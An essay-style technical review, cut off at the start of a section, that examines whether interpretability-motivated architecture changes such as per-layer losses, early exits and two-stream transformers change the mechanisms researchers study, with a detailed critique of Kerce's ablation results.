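# Do architecture changes made for interpretability alter the mechanisms they aim to reveal?

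## What the question is and how two models' mechanisms can be compared

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the calculations inside a neural network turn inputs into outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore have to study the trained network to find its mechanism, meaning the causal steps that lead from input to output.

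Most researchers study a network as they find it, but some change it first. They add a training signal at every layer, exits partway through, or extra prediction modules, or they train the network so that almost all of its connection weights are zero. These changes can make a network easier to interpret, but they also make it a different network. What a researcher then finds inside may result from the change and be absent from the ordinary model that people wanted to understand. The question is how often that happens and how anyone could tell.

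### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vector up through a stack of layers. That stack, with nothing attached to it, is the backbone. Each layer reads the running vector and adds its own result:

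x′ = x + Attention(x), and then x_next = x′ + MLP(x′)

The running vector is called the residual stream. The attention part of a layer has several heads, each of which copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, an output layer converts the vector into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

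*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes two consequences of this design that matter when comparing two models. First, the heads in a layer run in parallel and their results are added together, so swapping head 3 with head 7 changes only their labels. Second, the residual stream has no preferred axes, so rotating it along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it leaves the model's behavior unchanged. So neither "head 7" nor "the 40th number in the vector" means the same thing in two separately trained models.

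Every layer adds to one shared stream, so a researcher can feed the vector from an intermediate layer directly to the output layer to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. This method, called the logit lens, works well on some models and badly on others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) replaces it with a probe trained for each layer.

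The lens shows what someone can read from a state. To find out what the model depends on, researchers use ablation, which means setting a component's output to zero or some neutral value and observing what changes. Ablation has a known flaw, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured in *The Hydra Effect*. They took a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts of the kind "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and scored each layer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output contributes to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit moves when the researcher replaces the layer's output with its output on some other prompt and lets all later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least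 as large, since disrupting a layer should also disrupt the layers that rely on it.

The later layers compensated for the ablated ones, which is called self-repair or the Hydra effect. When the team ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed far more than it had in the intact model, and late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

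If a new training method weakens self-repair, ablating a head will do more damage in the new model than in the old one, even if the head does the same work in both when nothing is ablated. A difference in ablation results therefore has at least two possible explanations, a change in the head's work or a change in self-repair, and only measuring the head's direct effects in the undamaged models can distinguish them.

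Layers also undo one another's work when nothing has gone wrong. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which runs from 1 for the same direction through 0 for unrelated directions to −1 for opposite ones. In 5 of 7 open model families, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and it reached −0.4 for some pairs. They interpret this as each layer writing content that the next layer partly removes. A training method that requires a good prediction from every intermediate state might well discourage this temporary content, and so change the pattern. GPT-2, which interpretability researchers often study, is one of the two families without the pattern, so even two unmodified designs can differ in something this basic.

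### Added losses, exits and heads

Deep supervision means training a network with a loss (a measure of error) on intermediate layers as well as on the final output. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014) gave the method its name in *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, and transparency of the hidden layers was one of their stated aims. They worked with image classifiers and attached a small classifier to each hidden layer. In general form the training objective is

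L = L_final + λ Σ w_l L_l

L_final is the ordinary loss on the model's final output, L_l is the loss on the prediction read out at layer l, w_l weights that loss, and λ scales all the added losses together. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Per-layer supervision gives every layer a nonzero weight. GoogLeNet, an image model of the same period, had auxiliary classifiers at only two layers. *Deeply-supervised Knowledge Synergy* (2019) treats this design as a special case of the same formula. *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision* (2022) does not count several losses on the last layer alone as deep supervision, because the extra signal has to enter at a hidden layer.

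Early exits use the same formula for another purpose. *BranchyNet* (2017) adds classifiers on side branches at chosen points of a network, so that easy inputs can leave early and save computation. A common rule is to stop at the first exit where the prediction's confidence is high enough. Early exits are one kind of auxiliary head, a term for any extra output module trained on a side task. Engineers often discard auxiliary heads once training ends.

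What the formula leaves out is where the gradient goes, and most of the question turns on that.

### Why the gradient decides

Training adjusts each weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient gives that direction, and backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards through every calculation that produced the loss. If a head is attached at layer 4, its loss depends on the head's own weights and on the vector at layer 4, which depends on the weights of layers 1 to 4. Backpropagation from the head's loss therefore computes a gradient for all of these weights. *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) makes the same observation about its side branch, whose loss depends on the early backbone weights as well as the branch's. *Fast Intent Classification for Spoken Language Understanding* (2019), which trains early exits on a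 weighted sum of their losses, also notes that all the exits affect the model's parameters.

A detached head learns from the layer-4 vector but sends no gradient back to layers 1 to 4. The training code can do this by treating that vector as a constant when it computes the head's gradient. Freezing a finished backbone and training the head afterwards has the same result. Alain and Bengio (2016) built their probes this way in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared them to thermometers. Their diagrams mark where the gradient is blocked with the symbol for a diode, which lets current through in only one direction.

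A toy network gives a numerical example of the difference. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The task is to output x₁ + x₂. Layer 1 computes h = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂. Layer 2 also receives x₂ and outputs h + b·x₂. Suppose ordinary training ends at a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0, b = 1. Layer 1 then handles x₁, layer 2 handles x₂, and the final loss (half the average squared error) is zero.

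We can attach a head after layer 1 that predicts the answer as c·h, with c starting at 1. At this point h contains only x₁, so the head's loss is 0.5.

- With the head detached, only c can move. Its gradient is zero, because c = 1 is already the best the head can do with x₁ alone. The head's loss stays at 0.5, and the backbone stays where it was.
- With the gradient flowing and λ = 1, the head's loss has a gradient of −1 on a₂. A step of size 0.1 moves a₂ from 0 to 0.1. The head's loss drops to 0.405, but the output is now x₁ + 1.1x₂, and the final loss rises from 0 to 0.005. On the next step the final loss pulls b down to 0.99, while a₂ climbs to 0.18.

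If training continues with small steps, it stops at the only setting where both losses are zero: a₁ = 1, a₂ = 1, b = 0, c = 1. The head never sent any gradient to b. Layer 2 changed because training on the final loss compensated for the head's effect on layer 1.

| | Layer 1 writes | Layer 2 adds | Output | Output with layer 2 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No head, or a detached head | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ |
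| Head whose gradient reaches the backbone | x₁ + x₂ | nothing | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ |

The two networks give the same output for every input. But a researcher who studied only the second would correctly report that its answer is complete after layer 1 and that layer 2 does nothing, and neither statement is true of the original.

In the toy example, any a₂ and b that add up to 1 give a final loss of zero. Where ordinary training stops depends on the starting values; if both start at 0, they end at a half each. The added loss selects one of these solutions. Lee and colleagues proved a more general version of this for their own objective. They showed that weights that satisfy the hidden-layer losses can always be extended to satisfy the final one, but the reverse need not hold. In their proof, the later layers copy their input, as layer 2 ends up doing in the toy example.

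A detached exit leaves the backbone's weights unchanged, but an answer taken from that exit uses fewer layers than the full model, so the deployed system can still behave differently. A gradient that reaches the backbone changes what training optimises, but the effect on the trained model could be slight if λ is small or if the backbone would have satisfied the added loss anyway. Finding out how large the effect is in real models requires experiments.

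### Three possible answers

The change may reveal structure that was already there, and a researcher could mistake that structure for an effect of the change. Alain and Bengio fitted detached probes to ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier trained without intermediate losses. The probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. If they had first seen this pattern in a deeply supervised network, they would naturally have suspected that the added losses had produced it, but ResNet-50 shows that the pattern can arise without them.

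Alternatively, the change may create the structure, as the head does in the toy example. Lee and colleagues intended this effect. In slides for their 2025 retrospective, *Beyond the Final Layer*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe the original question as whether one can "force intermediate layers to learn classifiable features". They also compare feature maps trained with and without deep supervision, and call the supervised ones more intuitive. That is a success for someone building a classifier, but a reason for caution for anyone hoping to learn about the unsupervised network.

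The remaining possibility is that the two models share general patterns but differ in the details. For example, both might copy a name from earlier in the sentence but use different attention heads, two layers apart. This answer is probably the easiest to believe and the hardest to test, because almost any two language models will look alike if described vaguely enough. It is informative only if the researcher states beforehand which pattern the models should share and what would count as its absence.

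### What "the same" can mean

Two models can be the same in their outputs, in their representations or in their causal structure.

Sameness of outputs means that two models give the same answers or reach the same accuracy. It is easy to measure, and papers on modified models routinely report it. For instance, Lee and colleagues used test scores to address the worry that supervising hidden layers would interfere with the final result. Test scores can establish whether the classifier still works, but not whether it works in the same way, as the toy example shows.

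Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that a single behaviour can have many different explanations. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit (a subset of connected components that suffices for the behaviour). They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly alone, and on average about 536 consistent ways to read the neurons of each circuit as logic gates. They also searched the network for matches to just two candidate algorithms, and found 159 places where one or the other fitted perfectly under intervention. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000.

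If a modified model and an ordinary one each contain dozens of circuits that would pass the same tests, finding the same circuit in both is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks. Finding different circuits is also weak evidence of a difference, because the search may have returned two of the many that both models contain. Méloux and colleagues grant that toy networks differ greatly from language models, and in their own experiments training on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. They also allow that a researcher who only wants to predict or steer a model may not need a unique explanation. But a claim that two models share a mechanism needs stronger evidence.

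Two models have the same representations if their internal vectors carry the same information in the same arrangement, up to a rotation or some other simple transformation. This is closer to having the same mechanism but doesn't guarantee it, because a model can hold information it never uses and different attention heads can write much the same thing to the residual stream.

The question is whether the two models have the same causal structure. This requires corresponding parts to play corresponding roles, so that intervening on one model has the same effect as the matching intervention on the other.

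### Testing for a shared mechanism

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two models share an algorithm without first describing it. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. No one can list all those models, so they sample some. They create a variant of model A by ablating or perturbing components outside its circuit for some task, which should leave its algorithm unchanged, and do the same for model B. They then test whether A's internal vectors are closer to those of its own variant or to those of B, measuring distance as the error left after fitting the best linear map in each direction.

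If A and B run the same algorithm, B should be like any other variant of A, so A's own variant should be closer to A than B is about half the time. The score, called congruity, is then near 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0. Fitting the map in both directions matters because a good map may exist in only one. In the toy example above, the original network's internal values (x₁ and x₁ + x₂) are enough to reconstruct the modified network's, but the modified network holds only x₁ + x₂, and no linear map can recover x₁ from that.

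The congruity score was tested on models whose algorithms were known. The test used six algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four that sort the list and two that count. Each was written by hand as a transformer and made into 100 variants. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs barely distinguished them. But congruity was high between models with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the different sorting methods, and fell to 0.01 between sorters and counters. This graded result fits the possibility that details differ while a broad pattern stays shared.

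Sun and Toneva then compared real language models on indirect-object identification, a much-studied task in which the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia family. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models had unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not fully explain why.

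This is the most promising test available for the present question, but I have two reservations. First, making variants requires already knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and Méloux and colleagues give reason to doubt that circuits are unique. Second, the test measures representations, so it compares interpretations only indirectly. Sun and Toneva prove that representational distance limits how different two interpretations can be, and vice versa, but the limits are loose when one interpretation has very dissimilar implementations. They also compared separately released model families, so the natural next experiment would be to run the test on a model and an otherwise identical one with the modified architecture.

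### What a good comparison needs

The comparison needs an unmodified model with otherwise the same architecture, data, optimiser and amount of computation. Without one, a researcher can describe what the modified model does but can't tell what the modification changed. Matching computation is difficult because extra heads require computation and can also speed up learning, as Lee and colleagues reported for theirs. Internal structure also depends on how far training has progressed. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent correction between neighbouring layers of the OLMo 7B model at 5% of its training, but saw it begin to appear by 21%. If the modified model simply learns faster, differences between the two models at the same step may reflect how far each has progressed. Comparing them at equal final loss as well guards against this.

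The comparison also needs several ordinary runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how much such runs differ. They trained 26 designs of small GPT-style models, up to 50 times each for those with 2 to 8 layers and 5 times each for the 12-layer ones. Since head numbers are arbitrary, they matched each head in one run to the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention pattern (which tokens it reads from, and how strongly) across 100 prompts. In an 8-layer model, the average similarity of the best matches was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were the least repeatable, especially in deeper models. The residual stream, which the heads write to, varied less between runs than the heads did.

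Comparisons between architectures need a baseline like that 0.70. If the fifth-layer heads of an ordinary and a modified 8-layer model match at 0.70, they differ no more than heads from two training runs with different seeds. The baseline also depends on the training recipe. When Bali and colleagues switched from the optimiser Adam to AdamW, which shrinks weights a little at each step, heads in the deeper models became clearly more repeatable while prediction quality barely changed. An ordinary model trained with a different optimiser is therefore a poor control for the modified one.

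Matching by attention pattern can pair heads that read from the same tokens but write different things. A stricter match would also compare what each head adds to the output and how the output changes when the head is removed. Other components can compensate for a removed head (self-repair), so the comparison should include both direct and total effects.

Last, the measurement method must not favor either model. Deep supervision can train a network to give readable predictions at every layer, so the logit lens will look better on it. Clearer logit-lens predictions may mean that the computation has moved to earlier layers, or only that the same computation now uses a format the output layer can read. Fitting new detached probes to both models removes some of that advantage, and interventions on the intermediate states can show whether later layers use what the probes find.

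## A loss at every layer in a small two-stream transformer

In the toy network, a loss on layer 1 moved computation out of layer 2. *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026) looked for a similar effect in a language model. Kerce trained two small transformers of the same design, one with a loss at every layer and one with a loss only at the end, then ablated the same attention heads in both. Kerce reports that ablation changed the first model's answers 5 to 23 times as much as the second's.

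Kerce attributes the difference to self-repair, arguing that ordinary training lets a network build backup paths that hide what any single head does, and that a loss at every layer prevents this. The matched control makes the experiment unusually relevant to this question, but the numbers support much less than Kerce concludes.

### Two streams and gated heads

Both models have six layers, numbered 0 to 5, with six attention heads each and a residual stream of 384 numbers. They learned from grade-school teaching texts. Kerce writes the residual stream x as the sum of two parts:

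x = x_t + x_e

The token stream x_t holds the embedding of the token at that position (the vector the model looks up for it) and stays fixed through all six layers. The context stream x_e starts at zero and collects everything the attention heads and MLPs write. Keeping the token stream fixed is meant to give the network one fewer place to store a backup copy of a computation.

It is doubtful that the split does this. In the paper's appendix, attention and the MLP both read the sum x and add their results to x_e. Leaving out the normalisation steps, the update is:

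x_e(next) = x_e + Attention(x) + MLP(x + Attention(x))

Adding the fixed x_t to both sides gives x(next) = x + Attention(x) + MLP(x + Attention(x)), which is how an ordinary transformer updates its residual stream. A layer can cancel the token's embedding by writing the embedding's negative into x_e. Under these equations, the two streams are only labels for parts of a single stream. Two companion papers use a version in which attention copies content from x_t alone, which does constrain the model. The trained models may have used that version too, but the printed equations describe the version without this constraint.

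The heads also have gates. Each head's output is

y_h = g_h ⊙ (A_h V_h)

where A_h V_h is what the head would ordinarily write and g_h is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, multiplied in entry by entry. The model computes the gate from the head's query, the vector that a position uses to find relevant earlier tokens. A gate near 0 silences the head at that position. Kerce expected gates to make heads specialise, and used them in both models.

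### How strong the added loss is

At every layer, the supervised model applies its own output layer to x and predicts the next token. In effect, it trains on its own logit lens. The objective is

L = L_final + λ Σ w_l L_l, with λ = 0.1 and w_l = (l + 1)/6 for layers 0 to 4

The weights run from 1/6 to 5/6 and sum to 2.5, or 0.25 after multiplying by λ. The five added losses together therefore have 25% of the final loss's weight, and the loss at layer 0 alone has less than 2%. A loss's influence on training may not match its weight, because an early layer's loss is usually higher than the final one and can have a larger gradient.

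The added losses also affect some layers more than others. Layer 0 receives gradient from all six losses, layer 4 from two, and layer 5 from only the final loss. Kerce ablated only heads in layer 5. The added losses can affect these heads only indirectly, by changing the earlier layers that feed into them or the output layer that all six losses share. Layer 2 in the toy network is in a similar position.

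The control has the same architecture, training data and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), but λ is zero.

### Where predictions settle

Kerce took 10,000 token predictions from each model and recorded the depth at which each one settled, meaning the earliest layer from which the top prediction no longer changes.

| Depth at which the prediction settles | Per-layer loss | Control |
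|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–1 | 26% | 5% |
| Layers 2–4 | 48% | 53% |
| Layers 5–6 | 26% | 42% |

The gap in the first row is large, but the training objective optimizes for it almost directly. The logit lens used to measure the gap favours the model that was trained on it. A tuned lens fitted to each model would be a fairer measure.

The last row also conflicts with the appendix's definition of depth. The appendix reserves the value 6 for predictions that never settle, but under its definition every prediction settles by layer 5, the last of the model's six layers, because the final layer always agrees with itself. Yet in a separate analysis of about 50,000 tokens, the largest cluster, with 4,953 tokens, has depth 6. The code may have compared each layer with the true next token instead of the model's final prediction. Depth 6 would then contain the model's mistakes, and the table would partly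 measure accuracy.

Kerce also grouped the predictions by 163 features, including their layer-by-layer probabilities and how sharply each head attends. The supervised model's groups were more distinct. One contained section headings that settled early, and another pronouns that settled late. The groups had almost no overlap with a clustering of the raw activations, which mostly sorted tokens by word type (an adjusted Rand index of 0.008, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). The features therefore do more than sort tokens by word type, but the low overlap isn't evidence that they capture computation, because random groups would also score near zero.

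### The ablation results

For the causal test, Kerce zeroed the output of two heads at a time and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. In layer 5, heads 4 and 5 are the "entity" heads, which attend to mentions of people and things, and heads 2 and 3 are the "anchor" heads, which attend to syntactic landmarks. The three tasks were keeping a word's capitalisation consistent with the context, resolving gendered pronouns, and Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronoun can be resolved only with knowledge of the world. A negative change means the heads had been helping.

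| Task | Cases | Heads ablated | Per-layer loss | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 8 | Entity | −11.4 | −2.1 | 5.4 |
| Gender | 16 | Anchor | −2.0 | −0.3 | 6.7 |
| Winograd | 50 | Entity | +1.15 | +0.05 | 23 |

The 23-fold ratio is the weakest of the three. The 95% confidence interval for the supervised model's mean runs from −0.38 to 3.12 points, and the control's from −0.12 to 0.23. Both include zero, so the ratio's numerator and denominator may each be zero. For the same reason, Kerce's inference that the entity heads interfere with Winograd reasoning has little support.

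The spread across the 50 Winograd cases is better evidence. The standard deviation was 6.32 points in the supervised model and 0.63 in the control, a tenfold difference that is very unlikely to come from the choice of sentences. In these two models, zeroing heads 4 and 5 disturbs individual answers far more under per-layer supervision. Kerce interprets the control's narrow spread as self-repair, but the spread would also be narrow if the control's heads wrote little to the residual stream on these sentences.

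It could also partly reflect the scale of measurement. A small shift δ in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, so the same shift moves a probability of 50% ten times as far as one of 2.6%. Kerce doesn't report the baseline probabilities, so nobody can tell how much this contributes. The paper also doesn't give either model's accuracy on Winograd schemas, where a six-layer model trained on school texts may well be guessing.

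The capitalisation result is the largest effect, but it rests on eight cases and has no confidence interval. Kerce describes it as an 11.4% fall in accuracy, but with eight cases accuracy can only change in steps of 12.5 points, so the number must measure something else. A heatmap in the same paper gives different values for the same heads and task, −2.7 for the supervised model and −0.7 for the control, a ratio of about 4. The table's figures are 4.2 times as large as the heatmap's for the supervised model and 3.0 times as large for the control, so a simple change of units can't explain the gap. The table may report the "capitalization ratio" from the paper's steering experiment and the heatmap a change in probability, but neither the text nor the appendix explains the difference.

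### Which heads do the work

The heatmap contains a more serious difficulty. It shows most of the combinations of heads and tasks, including some that the table leaves out:

| Model and heads | Capitalisation | Gender | Winograd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer loss, entity heads | −2.7 | −0.2 | +1.1 |
| Per-layer loss, anchor heads | no value | −2.0 | +0.3 |
| Control, entity heads | −0.7 | −3.3 | 0.0 |
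| Control, anchor heads | no value | −0.3 | +0.3 |

In the control, ablating the entity heads lowers the probability of the correct gendered pronoun by 3.3 points, more than any gender effect in the supervised model. The table's ratio of 6.7 comes from comparing heads 2 and 3 in both networks, although the control seems to use heads 4 and 5 for this task. Comparing each model's most important measured pair instead gives a ratio of about 0.6, which makes the control the more sensitive model.

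Kerce describes the control's pattern as smeared and entangled because heads labelled as entity heads affect gender, but head numbers are arbitrary, so the label may be wrong for that model. Without the labels, the control looks fairly specialised, because one pair of heads matters for gender and has little effect on capitalisation, while the other pair has little effect on gender. The evidence for a clean division of labour in the supervised model is also incomplete, since the heatmap has no value for the anchor heads on capitalisation.

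The appendix doesn't resolve this. It lists the two pairs by number and states only that "attention pattern analysis" identified them, without specifying which model was analyzed. The test has no matching step like the one Bali and colleagues used. A fair test would ablate every head and every pair in both models, then compare the largest effects or the whole distributions.

The steering experiment depends on the same choice of heads. Kerce multiplied the entity heads' attention by factors from 0 to 1.5 and recorded how often the model preserved capitalisation. The rate rose smoothly with the factor in both models, and its range was 4.3 times as wide in the supervised one, according to the figure's title. This could be useful for controlling the supervised model, but it adds little to the ablations as evidence about mechanism, because the heads and the task are the same and a factor of 0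 is an ablation. One would also expect a smooth curve from heads in the last layer, because their output passes through only one MLP and the output layer before it becomes a prediction.

### Whether self-repair explains the difference

These heads are also a poor place to look for self-repair because they are in the last layer. No attention layer follows layer 5, so of the two kinds of compensation that McGrath and colleagues found, only the change in late MLPs is possible here, apart from any effect of the final normalisation. Other heads in layers 0 to 5 might already supply the same information in the intact control. That would make the ablated heads redundant, but redundancy is different from self-repair, in which components change their behaviour after an ablation.

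A direct test exists. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures self-repair by ablating a set of heads S twice, once normally and once with a suspected backup u frozen:

repair(u | S) = m(ablate S) − m(ablate S, freeze u)

Here m is performance on the task. If u was compensating, freezing it makes performance worse and the difference is positive. In Kerce's models the natural candidate for u is the MLP of layer 5. If freezing it made the control as sensitive as the supervised model, that would support the self-repair account. If the control stayed insensitive, the heads must contribute less there. Kerce reports neither this measurement nor direct effects in the undamaged models.

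The ablation method may also favour one model. A head's output is rarely exactly zero in normal operation, so zeroing it gives later components inputs unlike those in training, as *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) notes about its own zero-ablations. Zeroing may disrupt a model less if its gates often close, because its later components were trained with some heads silent. Replacing each head's output with its average, as well as with zero, would show whether the result depends on the ablation method.

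Kerce also reports only one model of each kind and doesn't mention random seeds, so there is no baseline for ordinary variation between runs. The results may also not carry over to models of other sizes. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) ablated heads that help distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, and found clear effects in a model with 14 million parameters but very small ones in a model with 410 million. A small network can therefore depend noticeably on single heads without any per-layer loss.

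### Exposed or created

Kerce gives two different accounts of the outcome. The abstract states that changes to the architecture "can expose hidden modularity", as though ordinary networks already contained specialised heads hidden by their backups. But the conclusion describes modularity as something that "can be engineered" through the training objective, and the discussion mentions "structure that per-layer supervision creates".

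The experiment is designed to test the second claim. It compares two networks that differ only in their training loss, so any reliable difference between them is an effect of the loss. With several seeds and properly matched heads, this design could establish that per-layer supervision makes a network depend more on single heads. The current data make that plausible for capitalisation and for the spread on Winograd sentences, but count against it for gender.

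Running more seeds could not establish the first claim, that the loss exposed a structure. That requires finding the structure in a network trained without the loss, and the paper reports that no such clean division appears in the control. Kerce would answer that the control's backups conceal it. That may be true, but it needs evidence from inside the control, such as the freezing test above.

Another option would be to continue training the finished control with the per-layer loss and track each head throughout. If the heads that contributed most to capitalisation beforehand were also the ones whose ablation did damage afterwards, exposure would be the better description. If other heads took over capitalisation, the loss would have reorganised the network. Heads also change under further training with the original loss, so this experiment would need a second control that continues training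 with that loss.

### What the two-stream design costs

Neither of Kerce's models is an ordinary transformer, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. Both have gates and a frozen token stream that either constrains them or, if the printed equations are right, has no effect. Two companion papers provide some of the missing comparisons, but neither reports results for per-layer supervision.

In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) let attention copy content only from the token stream. Context can still affect where heads attend, but once the token stream is frozen, heads can copy only the embeddings of input tokens. In an ordinary transformer, a head can also copy what earlier heads and MLPs wrote at another position, which lets information travel in several hops. The restriction makes attention patterns easier to interpret, because the token a head attends to is the source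 of what it copies. It also rules out mechanisms that depend on copying those earlier outputs, so we know without an experiment that it changes how the model can compute.

Kerce and Fox also limit how heads exchange content. In the mildest version, called Kronecker mixing, one head can pass content to another only after multiplying all of it by a single number. Stricter versions isolate the heads from one another, first in attention and then in the MLPs too. The other paper, *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), tests a similar series, including a "late fusion" model that combines a frozen token stream with isolated attention heads. That model's two streams meet only at the output layer.

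| Change | Compared with | Training text | Loss before → after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kronecker mixing in attention | Two streams, no limits on mixing | School texts | 2.42 → 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Isolated attention heads | Two streams, no limits on mixing | School texts | 2.42 → 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Isolated attention and MLPs | Two streams, no limits on mixing | School texts | 2.42 → 2.62 | 7.9% |
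| Frozen token stream | One stream, Kronecker mixing | School texts | 2.58 → 2.66 | about 3% |
| Frozen token stream | Ordinary transformer | Children's stories | 1.811 → 1.840 | 1.6% |
| Late fusion | Ordinary transformer | Children's stories | 1.811 → 1.906 | 5.2% |
| Frozen stream, isolated attention and MLPs | Ordinary transformer | Children's stories | 1.811 → 2.102 | 16% |

The advertised performance drop of 2.5% to 8% comes from the first three rows. Kerce and Fox call their baseline standard transformer behaviour, but it already has two streams, so these figures leave out the drop caused by separating the streams. The strictest design performs 16% worse than an ordinary transformer. Part of that gap may be due to size, since the strictest design has 13.4 million parameters and the ordinary model has 22.2 million.

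None of these figures measures how much the per-layer loss hurts performance. The dual-stream paper describes that loss as optional and doesn't use it in the main experiments, and Kerce gives no validation loss for either model in the ablation study. In another of the dual-stream paper's comparisons, gates raised the loss from 1.80 to 1.88.

Separate streams can make a language model better. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) built a different two-stream transformer, with one stream for predicting the next token and one for storing information that later tokens will need. At 1.6 billion parameters, it matched the validation loss of a standard transformer using 2.6 times fewer training tokens. Its mechanisms could still differ from those of a standard transformer.

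A model with several streams also does not necessarily use them separately. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* examines language models with several parallel residual streams and finds that both the signal and the interpretable features gather in one dominant stream. Kerce and Fox found an imbalance in a version of their design where attention updates the token stream. Removing the token stream raised the loss by 36%, compared with 9.5% for the context stream.

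### Comparisons with an ordinary transformer

The late-fusion paper includes an ordinary transformer, which allows a rough comparison of mechanisms. Kerce and Fox used 29 instances to test how often each head attends most strongly to the word that a pronoun refers to. The two models' best heads were about equally accurate, at 48.3% for the late-fusion model and 46.9% for the ordinary one, a difference of less than one instance. However, the late-fusion model's best head was in layer 4, while the ordinary model's was in layer 1.

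Kerce and Fox emphasise that late fusion concentrates the heads that link pronouns to their referents in layers 3 and 4, which makes them easier to find. To support this, they compare the late-fusion model's five best heads with heads in the same positions in the ordinary model, where accuracy is mostly below 15%. As with the entity and anchor heads, this assumes that heads in the same position correspond across the two models. Comparing each model's best heads is fairer, and suggests that both models learn to link pronouns to their referents, but at different depths. The late-fusion model also has more heads that are right over 30% of the time, 12 against 7, so the architecture may also affect how many heads learn the task.

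Kerce and Fox score each head by how much its attention to a word changes when that word moves from first to last among the candidates. They treat high-scoring heads as tracking position, separate from the heads that track meaning. But in both models the best pronoun head has one of the highest position scores (0.23 in the late-fusion model and 0.19 in the ordinary one), which is another similarity the paper doesn't discuss. By this measure, the two functions overlap in the same head, with or without separate streams.

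This affects the paper's main intervention, in which Kerce and Fox switched off the heads with high position scores and measured whether pronouns still attended more to a suitable tool than to a container, in sentences like "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it." They report the damage as Cohen's d, the change divided by the spread across cases. It was −0.158 for late fusion, −0.298 for the ordinary transformer and −0.672 for the strictest design. The abstract compares −0.158 with −0.672 and calls the latter a baseline, but −0.672 comes from the strictest design, which is the most heavily modified model. The damage to late fusion was about half the damage to the ordinary transformer.

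Even that may overstate the benefit. The late-fusion model's preference for the tool was already very weak, and switching off the heads cut it by 86%, from 0.0058 to 0.0008. The strictest design lost 66% of a stronger preference. So d can be small even when a model loses nearly all of a weak ability, which makes it hard to agree with Kerce and Fox that semantic processing "remains intact".

Kerce's later paper, *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers* (2026), comes closest to the comparison the per-layer experiment needs. Kerce trained models with one stream or two, each with and without a loss at every layer, and matched their vocabularies and parameter counts. Kerce then measured how many independent directions in an intermediate state noticeably affect the predicted probabilities. This number is the effective rank of the covariance of the tokens' output vectors,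 weighted by the probability the model gives each token. It was about 8, out of 516 dimensions, in standard single-stream models. Separating the streams raised it by up to 22, even without the added losses, while adding a loss at every layer raised it by less.

By this measure, both models in the ablation study were meant to share the larger of the two changes, so comparing them can't show its effect. Effective rank describes the shape of the intermediate states, not which heads do what. But the four-way design includes the ordinary transformer that the ablation study lacks. Repeating the ablations on all four kinds of model, with several seeds of each, would show how much of the sensitivity comes from the loss, how much comes from the streams, and whether the loss has the same effect in a network with one stream.

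## Early exits in image and text classifiers, with the backbone frozen or trained

Early exits allow a more direct test of the gradient's role than Kerce's experiment, because an engineer can attach the same exits to the same backbone and choose whether their gradient reaches it. Krzepkowski, Michaluk and colleagues (2024), in *Joint or Disjoint*, ran this comparison on image classifiers. They extended it to text in a 2025 version with Piotr Kubaty as first author, *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*

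### Earlier evidence that exits affect the backbone

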